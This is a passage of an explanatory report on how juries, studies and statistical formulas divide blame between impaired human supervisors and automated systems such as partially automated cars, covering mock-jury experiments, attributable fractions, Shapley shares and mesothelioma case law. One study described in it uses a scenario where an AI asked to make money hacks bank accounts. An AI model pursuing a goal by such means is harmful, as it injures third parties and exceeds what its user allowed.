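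In the first study, 786 Americans recruited online rated human drivers about 17 points higher for blame and causation than machines that had made the same mistake. Machines averaged 68 when both drivers were machines. A machine main driver averaged only 57 when its standby was human, even though it had behaved the same way. Across five studies, it made no consistent difference which driver had the last chance to act.

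The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. It was 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, but under 3 points in a replication with a nationally representative sample of 2,000. The smaller gap is still statistically reliable, but it only weakly supports the researchers' warning that juries will put too little pressure on carmakers.

Some later results seem to contradict this one. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about a single driver who made a mistake and crashed, and they blamed the driver more when it was a machine. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, found the same with 2,647 people when the story left out the details of the accident. But in both studies the machine had no human to share the blame with. Supervision itself also seems to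 attract blame. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

The pattern also appears outside driving. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without learning which member was at fault. They gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility if the other member was an AI than if it was another human, even when they had to imagine being that human. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less autonomy. They had not registered their predictions in advance. Also, a story that leaves out who erred is a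 poor match for a crash in which everyone knows the driver was drunk.

### Does blame follow the ability to intervene?

A supervisor who has lost track of the road may be unable to react in time. People might blame her less for that, at least if she did not choose to stop watching. In an online experiment, 250 people each read one of five stories in which a partially automated car suddenly prompted its driver to take over, the driver failed to, and the car crashed. The driver was either attentive or had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by something the driver chose to do, such as using the entertainment system, or by a wandering mind.

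Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware of the situation than attentive ones, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. But they did not hold less able drivers less responsible. They rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and the daydreamer about as responsible as the driver who had chosen the distraction. With only 50 people per story, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of distraction. Participants did not blame the car or its manufacturer more when the driver was distracted. Four in five participants had never or rarely driven such a car, and the researchers did not tell them how hard it is to keep monitoring one.

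The researchers think a person's responsibility should decrease as their ability does, so they see a mismatch here. Many participants wrote instead that the driver had accepted the job of watching by using the system. This reasoning bases blame on an earlier choice, like the argument that a drunk driver is to blame for deciding to drink. It is weakest when applied to the daydreaming driver.

People do feel less responsible when a system visibly takes their choices away. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. The researchers rigged the last emergency so that every action led to a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as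 responsible as those with six. This does not contradict the crash experiment, because a greyed-out button is easier to recognize as a constraint than a stranger's lapse of attention, and people may judge themselves by different standards than they apply to others.

### Drunk and tired drivers

Very few experiments vary the kind of impairment while an automated system is driving. Wotton, Bennett and colleagues (2022) ran one with 205 people, reported in *Attention all "drivers"*. Participants read about cars that hit a pedestrian while the driver was on the phone, asleep, working or under the influence. Separate groups read about cars with no, partial, high or full automation. What the driver was doing had no significant effect on blame. At higher levels of automation, participants blamed the driver less, though the driver's share never fell to zero, and blamed the manufacturer and the government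 more.

On this evidence, a jury might treat the Philadelphia driver much like a sober driver on her phone. But each automation group had only about 50 people, and all four drivers were so plainly failing to watch the road that drinking may have added little further blame.

Older research without any automation did find a difference. In *Young drivers' perceptions of culpability of sleep-deprived versus drinking drivers* (2012), 295 university students read about a fatal crash and rated a driver who had been drinking as more culpable than one who had gone without sleep. They found driving while tired understandable and driving after drinking definitely wrong. In *Lay Perceptions of Responsibility and Accountability for Fatigue-Related Road Crashes* (2009), small groups heard the summing-up from a court case about a tired truck driver and then acted as juries. They acquitted more often than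 they convicted, whether the defendant was a person or a corporation. One factor they considered important was whether the defendant had been aware of the sleepiness, which the court in Bushnell also relied on.

None of these experiments varied both the driver's drinking and the quality of the system's design, so they cannot show whether anger at a drunk driver makes jurors overlook a bad design. A direct test would need four versions of the Philadelphia crash, with the driver drunk or sober and the gaze monitor good or poor. If a poor monitor added less to Ford's share of the blame when the driver was drunk, anger might be the reason. But participants might also reasonably doubt that a drunk driver would have responded to a better monitor, so the story would have to state that she would have responded.

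### Where the AI system's share goes

A court cannot assign fault to an AI system, but many people want to. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where people shift that blame when the law does not let the AI bear it. Each of their 199 American participants judged two of four stories about generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

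In the first round, 36 percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. Each participant answered separately for each story, and 97 of the 389 answers assigned the AI some fault. Participants did this most often in the two stories where the deployer had also helped cause the harm.

The researchers say that blame *leaks* when the AI system's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They illustrate their two measures of leakage with three participants who each first assigned 10 percent of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI system.

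The absolute measure compares the second answer with a split of 10/55/35, in which the deployer takes over the whole 15 percent. Anything the deployer does not take over counts as leakage. The proportional measure instead assumes that the three remaining shares keep their relative sizes. It multiplies each share by 100/85, which gives about 12/47/41, and counts as leakage only what the victim or user bears beyond that. The last column of the table assumes a hypothetical loss of $100,000, with each defendant paying only its own share.

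| Second answer (victim/deployer/user) | Leakage, absolute measure | Leakage, proportional measure | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/55/35 | None | None | $55,000 |
| 12/47/41 | 8 points | None | $47,000 |
| 25/30/45 | 25 points | About 17 points | $30,000 |

The third participant assigned the deployer less fault after the AI system dropped out than before. Of the answers in which participants had blamed the AI, 73 percent showed leakage by the absolute measure and 27 percent by the proportional one. Both counts exclude very small shifts.

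Whether 73 or 27 percent is the right figure depends on what should have happened to the AI system's share. The absolute measure fits the view that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues offer that view only as an illustration. The proportional measure follows what many American courts do with the share of a wrongdoer who cannot pay. By that standard, most people who blamed the AI did not shift an unfair part of its share onto the victim or the user. Even 27 percent may be too high, because some people may have changed their minds between answers, and no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

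None of the four stories had an impaired supervisor, but the user is the nearest equivalent. In a car crash, the driver is the user, and if she sues over her injuries, she is also the victim. Leakage in either direction would then reduce the damages she recovers.

### When jurors can see the money

Nguyen and colleagues then asked everyone to divide the fault a third time, with an on-screen calculator that showed how much the deployer and the user would each pay under each split, and how much the victim could recover. Two-thirds of the participants learned a legal rule with a threshold, such as the 50% bar. The others learned only rules under which payments change smoothly with the percentages.

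Few people changed their answers to get past a threshold. Of the 258 answers from people who had learned about a threshold rule, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Nine of the 10 moved in the victim's favor. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and otherwise repeated the same reasons. Under a rule that bars recovery at 50 percent fault, that change would raise the victim's recovery on a $100,000 loss from nothing to $51,000. Another participant raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent after assuming, with no basis in the story, that the deployer had led the user to believe the data would be safe. No one who explained why they crossed the threshold mentioned the money.

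The threshold rules together made answers on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more common (95 percent confidence interval, 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a significant effect, but the estimates are imprecise enough that one of them could shift answers by 10 points or more. Real juries may also respond more strongly. The researchers cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 percent than juries in states without a bar. That study compared different states, so something other than the rule could explain the difference.

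### Users, AI systems and developers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied longer chains of people and machines. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. In a second study, participants who read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62, although the AI was closer to the harm.

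When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack, people rated the human's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had done the same thing. People also judged the human more severely in the driving studies.

The fourth study added a developer that had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer about as strong a cause as the AI. Their ratings of the AI barely changed, but their ratings of the user fell, even though the user in this version had left the system unsupervised. In a trial like Benavides, evidence that the manufacturer skipped a safety step might therefore both raise the manufacturer's share of the blame and make the driver look less responsible.

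In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating as a cause dropped from 51 to 25, though the user had done nothing different. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is also sensitive to how the AI is described. The two ratings come from separately recruited groups whose average ages were about 45 and 38, so the drop may not be due to the description alone. All five studies also concern a deliberate crime, which is quite different from missing a hazard on a highway.

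### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

An AI system's warning can be evidence against the person who ignored it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomized experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

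| What the mock jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the story had no AI | 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right and have more sympathy for the doctor once they learn that AI makes errors. That explains why jurors would be hard on a doctor who overruled a correct AI, but it is less obvious why learning the error rate helped a doctor whose AI had also missed the bleed.

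Mock jurors also blamed a radiologist less for missing a bleed if the radiologist had formed an independent opinion before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care after reading the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it. The figure was 53 percent when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

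In one experiment, following an AI's advice made a doctor seem more reasonable only when the AI recommended standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults about a cancer patient harmed by her treatment. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who accepted the advice scored 5.5 on a seven-point scale of reasonableness, and one who rejected it scored 4.7. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the two scored about the same. German doctors, whose expert opinions carry great weight in German courts, also judged a doctor who rejected standard advice less reasonable than one who followed it.

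These participants judged only the doctor, so the results do not show how they would have split the fault with the AI's developer. The doctors in the stories also were not tired or drunk. But the results suggest why the number of warnings mattered to both sides in Benavides. Ignoring a warning makes the driver look worse, while a system that also missed the hazard may partly excuse the driver. A driver's lawyer might also want the jury to hear how often the system gives false alarms.

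### From ratings to verdicts

Lawyers and insurers settle cases by predicting what a jury would do, so these experiments are useful to them, but the figures cannot be used directly to predict how a jury would divide fault. Most of the experiments asked for a separate rating of each party. Someone who rates a driver 80 and a carmaker 60 is not dividing the fault 57/43, and may think that both deserve severe blame. Nguyen and colleagues did ask for percentages adding up to 100, but their participants decided alone after reading a paragraph, whereas a jury hears experts from both sides and has to reach a verdict together. Real jurors may also be harder on companies than the driving studies suggest. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

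Even a perfect prediction of how people divide blame would not show that they divide it correctly. If most people would give a distracted driver 70 percent of the fault, calling that share too high or too low requires a standard independent of what people think. The researchers who studied distracted drivers applied a different standard from many of their participants, and more data on people's opinions will not settle which standard is better.

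Experiments can reveal inconsistency, though, by showing that people assign different blame for the same conduct. It is hard to justify halving the user's causal role because a story describes the AI as two parts instead of one. The 11 points a machine driver gains with a human on standby are easier to defend, because when both drivers are machines, one company may have to answer for two failures.

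## Attributable fractions: dividing risk instead of fault

Epidemiologists measure a factor's contribution to harm by comparing rates across many people. The resulting percentage does not depend on how angry people are at a drunk driver. But if some of the harm occurred only because two factors combined, someone still has to decide how to divide that harm between them.

### Relative risk and the attributable fraction

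The *relative risk* of a factor is the rate of harm with it divided by the rate without it. If drunk drivers have 10 crashes for every 2 that similar sober drivers have, the relative risk is 5. The *attributable fraction* is the proportion of harms among exposed cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. Here the exposed cases are the crashes of drunk drivers. If RR is the relative risk:

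Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

With a relative risk of 5, the attributable fraction is 4/5, or 80 percent. Of every ten crashes involving a drunk driver, eight are extra and two would have happened anyway. If a quarter of all crashes involve a drunk driver, drunkenness accounts for 80 percent of that quarter, or 20 percent of all crashes.

Dividing risk between an AI system and its supervisor requires four rates, one for each combination of their conditions. In this invented example, the rates are serious crashes per 100,000 hazards, such as stopped cars.

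| | System works | System is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sober supervisor | 2 | 6 |
| Impaired supervisor | 10 | 50 |

When the supervisor is impaired and the system is faulty, there are 50 crashes. A sober supervisor with the same faulty system would have had 6, so impairment accounts for 44 of the 50, or 88 percent. The impaired supervisor with a working system would have had 10, so the fault accounts for 40, or 80 percent, and the two fractions add up to 168 percent.

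### Why the total can exceed 100 percent

Each fraction is the share of crashes we could prevent by correcting one failure, and many crashes could be prevented by correcting either. From the baseline of 2, impairment alone adds 8 crashes and a system fault alone adds 4. If the two effects simply added up, there would be 14 crashes when both were present. There are 50, and the extra 36 come from *interaction*, the difference between the factors' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Either a sober supervisor or a working system would have prevented those 36 crashes, so both fractions include them.

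Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain such cases with a model in which several components together make up a sufficient cause of a disease. Each component is necessary to that mechanism, so removing any one stops it. For example, the gene for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people who eat too much of an amino acid called phenylalanine. The disability is therefore fully attributable to the gene and also fully attributable to the diet.

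Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, use the same disorder to show that these fractions vary with circumstances. If everyone ate a diet low in phenylalanine, the fraction attributable to the gene would fall towards zero, even though the gene had not changed. Similarly, impairment multiplies the crash rate by 5 when the system works but by more than 8 when it is faulty. A fraction estimated on one fleet of cars may therefore be wrong for another.

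A total above 100 percent is harmless if the purpose is prevention. An agency choosing between alcohol detectors and better sensors can use the fact that detectors would prevent up to 88 percent of these crashes and sensors up to 80 percent. The total becomes a problem when the fractions are used to divide compensation. Greenland and Robins point out that if each responsible party paid its attributable fraction of the loss, the victim could receive more than the whole loss. On a loss of $1 million, the supervisor would owe $880,000 and the manufacturer $800,000.

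### Making the shares add up

To divide the loss, we need *responsibility shares*, which are percentages assigned to each contributor, including background risk, under a rule that makes them add up to 100. One way to calculate them is to correct the failures one after another and credit each correction with the crashes it prevents.

| Order of correction | Impairment | System fault | Background |
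|---|---|---|---|
| System first: 50 → 10 → 2 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| Supervisor first: 50 → 6 → 2 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Average of the two | 52% | 44% | 4% |

Each row adds up to 100, but the system's share is 80 percent in one order and 8 percent in the other, because the first correction is credited with all the crashes that needed both failures. Neither order is more correct, so the obvious compromise is to average the shares from the two orders.

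This average is the *Shapley value*, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. With more contributors, the average covers every possible order, which means 6 orders for three contributors and 24 for four. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez proposed using it to divide a loss among several wrongdoers.

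The rule has some attractive properties. The shares always add up to the whole, a factor that never changes the risk gets nothing, and two factors with identical effects get equal shares. In the example, each failure gets the crashes it adds alone plus half of the 36 that come from their interaction, so the supervisor's share is 8 + 18 = 26 and the system's is 4 + 18 = 22.

Like the graded measures of causation, though, this method depends on how finely one divides events. Suppose drink and a phone both impaired the supervisor, and each of the 36 joint crashes required both of these and the system fault. If the drink and the phone count as separate factors, the system's part of those crashes falls from a half to a third, and its total share falls from 44 to 32 percent. A manufacturer would therefore want to list each of the driver's errors separately, and a plaintiff would want to do the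 same with the car's defects.

The Shapley value also doesn't depend on fault. If the crash rates are the same, a supervisor who had a stroke gets the same 52 percent as one who was drunk. Under comparative negligence, the stroke victim would normally get zero.

### A formula for two causes

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, reach the same shares by a different route. They sort individual cases by what would have happened under each combination of the two factors, and divide responsibility separately for each type. Their main rule gives all of the responsibility to a factor that made the difference alone and splits it equally if both factors played an active part. Applied to the 50 crashes, it works like this:

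| Type of crash | Supervisor / system | Number among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Happens only if both fail | 50 / 50 | 36 to 40 |
| Happens whenever the supervisor is impaired | 100 / 0 | 4 to 8 |
| Happens whenever the system is faulty | 0 / 100 | 0 to 4 |
| Happens if either fails | 50 / 50 | 0 to 4 |
| Happens regardless | 0 / 0 | 2 |

The first type is a backup, like the double-checked drug dose, and the fourth is a chain, like the silent alarm and the drunk nurse. The four crash rates do not reveal exactly how many crashes belong to each type. However, the unknown numbers move together. One more chain crash means one more backup crash and one fewer crash of each type that depends on a single failure, so the totals for the supervisor and the system stay the same. Luo and colleagues prove that the shares depend only on the four rates. If R with two subscripts is the crash rate, with the first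 subscript 1 for an impaired supervisor and the second 1 for a faulty system:

- Supervisor's share = (R₁₁ + R₁₀ − R₀₁ − R₀₀) / 2R₁₁ = (50 + 10 − 6 − 2) / 100 = 52%
- System's share = (R₁₁ + R₀₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₀) / 2R₁₁ = (50 + 6 − 10 − 2) / 100 = 44%
- Background = R₀₀ / R₁₁ = 2 / 50 = 4%

Luo and colleagues do not mention the Shapley value, but a little algebra shows that for two factors the formulas are identical.

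The paper applies the method to lung cancer, using data from an older Norwegian study. The risk was 0.12 percent for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, and 4.51 percent with both. For people with both exposures, the simple attributable fractions are 85 percent for smoking and 79 percent for asbestos, which again add up to far more than 100 percent. The formula gives smoking 51.8 percent, asbestos 45.6 percent and background risk 2.7 percent.

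The split is nearly even because so many of these cancers needed both exposures. The four risks alone show only that between 67 and 79 percent did. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 71 percent in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, using information about a second health outcome and some further assumptions.

### The rule decides the joint cases

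The data don't require an equal split of the joint cases. Luo and colleagues compare their main rule with three others. A "balanced" rule assigns part of the responsibility to background vulnerability, even for cancers that would not have occurred without the exposures. A workplace-oriented rule assigns more responsibility to asbestos, because people may think a negligent employer is more blameworthy than a smoker. It also assigns asbestos 20 percent of the responsibility for cancers that smoking alone would have caused, because the employer created a hazardous environment. The third rule assigns more responsibility to smoking.

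| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Balanced | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

Two of the rules produce ranges because the unknown numbers of each type no longer cancel out. These ranges are narrow, and the choice of rule affects the result far more. With the same four risks, asbestos's share varies from 30 to 57 percent across the rules.

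The balanced rule would be hard to defend for car crashes. In the invented example, it assigns 38 percent to background risk, even though correcting both failures would prevent 96 percent of the crashes. Luo and colleagues suggest that the background share may represent the patient's own part in the illness. That interpretation is debatable for a smoker with lung cancer and makes no sense for a bystander killed by a car.

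The choice of rule matters less when one factor is dangerous on its own. In a second, artificial dataset, Luo and colleagues raised the risk from asbestos alone to 4 percent. Asbestos then got a larger share than smoking under every rule, including the one designed to assign more of the risk to smoking.

Greenland and Robins had anticipated the problem in 1988. They proposed that each party should pay for the cases due to its factor alone, plus a chosen proportion of the joint cases, and they called that choice "a legal rather than a scientific problem". In the crash example, treating the 36 interaction crashes as the joint cases gives these results:

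| How to divide the joint crashes | Supervisor | System | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| In proportion to the separate effects, 8 to 4 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| All to the supervisor | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| All to the system | 16% | 80% | 4% |

A court that wanted to be harder on drunk supervisors than on sleepy ones could assign the drunk ones a larger share of the joint crashes. Its percentages would then depend on a judgement about fault as well as on risk, and such judgements are what make jury percentages hard to check. The rates would still limit that judgement, since the manufacturer's share would stay between 8 and 80 percent however the court divided the joint crashes.

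### From a fraction to a legal probability

Lawyers have used attributable fractions more often to decide whether a factor caused a harm than to divide damages. The *probability of necessity* is a statistical version of the but-for test. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, define it as the probability that the harm would not have happened without the factor, given that both occurred. Under certain assumptions, it equals the attributable fraction.

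In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that causation is more likely than not. The attributable fraction passes 50 percent when the relative risk passes 2, so some courts have adopted a *doubling-of-risk* rule. According to Schachtman Law, a federal court in California held in Cook v. United States (1982), a case about a nerve disease that sometimes followed swine flu vaccination, that a relative risk above 2 met the plaintiff's burden of proof. The Texas Supreme Court also linked the two thresholds in Merrell Dow v. Havner (1997), a case about a drug that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects, but it refused to make a relative risk of 2 a "litmus test". *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces* describes some national insurance schemes that use the same rule to decide whether a cancer is work-related.

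In the invented example, both failures easily pass the test, with relative risks of 5 for the system fault and 8.3 for impairment. This fits the legal position that a harm can have several but-for causes. The test can show that each failure was probably a cause, but it doesn't determine how to divide the damages between them.

#### The objection of Greenland and Robins

Greenland and Robins argue against reading an attributable fraction as the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's disease. They imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 develop leukemia, but only 18 would have without the radiation. The attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent.

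Two very different explanations fit these numbers. In the first, radiation caused 6 of the cancers and had nothing to do with the other 18, so the true probability that it contributed to a given soldier's illness is 25 percent. In the second, radiation made all 24 soldiers fall ill five years early, so the true probability is 100 percent. Six of them would otherwise have fallen ill after the 20 years were up, so they count as extra cases. The other 18 would have fallen ill within the 20 years anyway, so they are not counted as extra, although each lost five healthy years. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

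Under a doubling rule, all 24 would lose their claims, even if the radiation had harmed them all. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complains that experts make this error so often that it has entered precedents and legislation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision, therefore treats the fraction as a lower bound. On that view, a relative risk above 2 can help a typical plaintiff, but one below 2 doesn't prove that the exposure probably wasn't the cause.

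The objection is weaker for crashes than for cancers, because a stopped car is a hazard for only a few seconds and the driver either hits it or does not. Greenland and Robins themselves accept the ordinary fraction when all that matters is whether the harm occurs by a certain time, as with deaths during childbirth. But a similar problem arises in a chain of failures when correcting either failure alone would not have prevented the crash. Neither attributable fraction counts such a crash, though a court following section 27 of the Restatement would treat both failures as causes. In the invented example, up to four of the 50 crashes could be of this kind.

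### Sienkiewicz v Greif

The British courts went further than a doubling rule, and the leading judgment is the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello worked from 1966 to 1984 at a factory that made steel drums, where her employer wrongfully exposed her to small amounts of asbestos dust. She died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a cancer nearly always caused by asbestos. Like everyone else, she had also breathed some asbestos from the general atmosphere. The trial judge found that the factory had increased her risk by 18 percent, from 24 to 28.39 cases per million. Since this was far short of doubling, he dismissed her daughter's claim.

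The Supreme Court held the company liable for the whole loss. Luo and colleagues cite this as a case in which the court assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure. That is right about the outcome, but the judges did not find that the factory had probably caused the disease, or that it deserved 100 percent of the responsibility in any statistical sense. They applied a special rule for mesothelioma, which has three parts:

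1. In Fairchild (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let victims sue any employer that had materially increased their risk, because science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease.
2. In Barker (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk.
3. Later in 2006, Parliament reversed the second ruling for mesothelioma and made each employer liable for the full loss.

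For a few months, Britain's highest court divided damages by risk instead of fault. Under Barker, Costello's employer might have owed about 15 percent, since 4.39 of the 28.39 cases per million came from the factory. After Parliament changed the law, it owed everything. The judges were uncomfortable with this. Lady Hale accepted that the company was fully responsible for a disease it probably did not cause, and Lord Brown warned that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril".

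The judges also discussed the doubling rule for other diseases, although Lady Hale noted that nothing they said about it was binding. Lord Phillips saw no reason in principle why a court could not use it when either of two separate causes could have produced the disease. He thought it did not apply when two agents act together, because a defendant who contributed to an indivisible disease is then liable in full anyway. He also called a relative risk of just over 2 a "tenuous basis" for a finding, partly because the data may be unreliable.

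Lord Rodger raised a more basic objection, using an example in which 30 of 100 workers would get dermatitis even if they could shower after work, and 70 would get it without showers. A worker without a shower who gets dermatitis is either one of the 30 who would have had it anyway or one of the extra 40. The statistics make the second more likely, but they don't show which group he is in. Unless a special rule applied, Lord Rodger also wanted some evidence about the individual. Lady Hale agreed with him about the doubling rule, but she defended statistics against judges who prefer their own instincts: "Surely statistical associations are at least as valuable as hunches about human behaviour".

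A car crash usually leaves far more individual evidence than a cancer, such as the recordings from the Philadelphia Ford. Statistics are most useful for estimating what would have happened with a sober driver or a better system, which no recorder can capture. Lord Phillips similarly observed that a court facing such a hypothetical question will probably have to consider what normally happens.

### Three assumptions

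#### No confounding

The formula assumes that impaired drivers crash more often because of the impairment, not because they differ from other drivers in other ways. For instance, drunk drivers are more likely to be on the road at night, when crashes are more common anyway. If researchers do not adjust for such differences, they will blame alcohol for some of the danger of driving at night.

*Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015), a study for NHTSA, compared more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed in Virginia Beach with about 6,000 who had not. Drivers with THC in their systems were 25 percent more likely to have crashed, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol. Cannabis may still have affected the Philadelphia driver, but a jury could not use the 25 percent figure to assign it a share.

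Automation has the same problem. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, examined Tesla figures that implied a crash rate 43 percent lower with Autopilot than with the car's more basic assistance features. Drivers mostly use Autopilot on freeways, where crashes are rarer. After he adjusted for road type, the advantage shrank to 10 percent.

#### Neither factor causes the other

Luo and colleagues assume that the two exposures do not affect each other. This is reasonable for alcohol and a sensor fault, because the car does not cause the drinking. The assumption fails when smooth automation makes the supervisor inattentive. In the example, a design change that both corrected the fault and kept the supervisor alert would cut the crash rate from 50 to 2. The design would then account for 96 percent of the crashes, not 80. The formula would still attribute 52 percent to the supervisor, because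 it treats her inattention as independent of the car.

#### Neither factor ever protects

The formula also assumes that neither factor ever prevents harm. This is usually reasonable for a system fault, because a car that misses hazards is rarely safer than one that detects them. It is much less reasonable when the factor is the use of automation itself, since automation may sometimes save a drunk driver's life by keeping her in her lane.

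Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 drunk drivers crash on a certain trip, with or without automation. The relative risk is 1, so the attributable fraction is zero. But automation may have prevented 4 of the crashes that would have happened without it and caused 4 new ones. In that case, it caused 40 percent of the crashes that happened with it on, but a court that relied on the attributable fraction would award the victims of those crashes nothing.

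The shares themselves can stop making sense. Here is another invented set of rates:

| Crashes per 100,000 hazards | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Sober driver | 2 | 3 |
| Drunk driver | 20 | 12 |

Automation makes sober drivers slightly worse and drunk drivers much better. For a crash involving both alcohol and automation, the formula gives alcohol 112.5 percent, background risk 16.7 percent and automation minus 29.2 percent. The shares still add up to 100 percent, but no court can order a company to pay a negative share of the damages. A negative share is useful to an agency deciding whether to allow the technology, but not to the family of somebody who died because the automation drove into a stopped car that even a drunk driver would have avoided.

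### What crash data exist

Researchers have measured the risk from alcohol fairly well. The Virginia Beach study and an older one by Richard Blomberg and colleagues, in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida, both compared drivers who had crashed with other drivers on the same roads.

| Blood alcohol (g/dL) | Relative risk, Virginia Beach | Relative risk, Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale | Attributable fraction |
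|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | About 4 | About 2.7 | 63–75% |
| 0.15 | About 12 | About 22 | 92–95% |

At 0.15, one relative risk is almost twice the other, yet the attributable fractions are nearly the same, because the fraction hardly changes once the relative risk is very high.

The Philadelphia driver's estimated blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19. By these studies' estimates, more than 90 percent of crashes by drivers who had drunk that much are attributable to alcohol. But most of those drivers did not meet a stationary car in the fast lane at night. The harder a hazard is for sober drivers to avoid, the smaller the share of crashes that alcohol can account for. If 30 of every 100 sober drivers would have hit the Elantra, alcohol could account for at most 70 percent of the crashes, even if every drunk driver hit it. Nobody knows how many sober drivers would have hit it, but the number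 would be higher among those looking at a phone.

The evidence on partial automation is more limited. The IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models and Goodall's analysis of Autopilot both compare driving with and without a type of automation. Neither compares crash rates for faulty and working systems, which the formula requires to calculate a manufacturer's share for a defect.

No published study appears to have compared crash rates for drunk drivers with partial automation on and off. The test-track experiment with drunk drivers recorded where they looked but not how often they crashed. A roadside study would need a very large sample. In a national survey in 2013 and 2014, about 1.5 percent of American drivers on weekend nights had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08. If one in twenty of them had been using partial automation, a sample of 10,000 drivers would have included only seven or eight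 drunk drivers using it. Data recorded by cars could cover far more trips, but the cars do not measure the driver's blood alcohol.

Separate studies of alcohol and automation cannot supply the missing data, because they do not show how the two interact. Suppose researchers in the invented example knew only the first three rates, 2, 10 and 6, and had to estimate the rate when both fail. They might assume that the two effects add, which gives 2 + 8 + 4 = 14, or that the relative risks multiply, which gives 2 × 5 × 3 = 30.

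| Crash rate when both fail | Supervisor | System | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, if the effects add | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 30, if the relative risks multiply | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| 50, as in the example | 52% | 44% | 4% |

The supervisor's share barely changes from the first row to the last, but the system's rises by half. On a $10 million loss, the manufacturer would owe $2.9 million under one assumption and $4.4 million under the other, and there are no crash data to show which assumption is right.

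## When the supervisor is an employee

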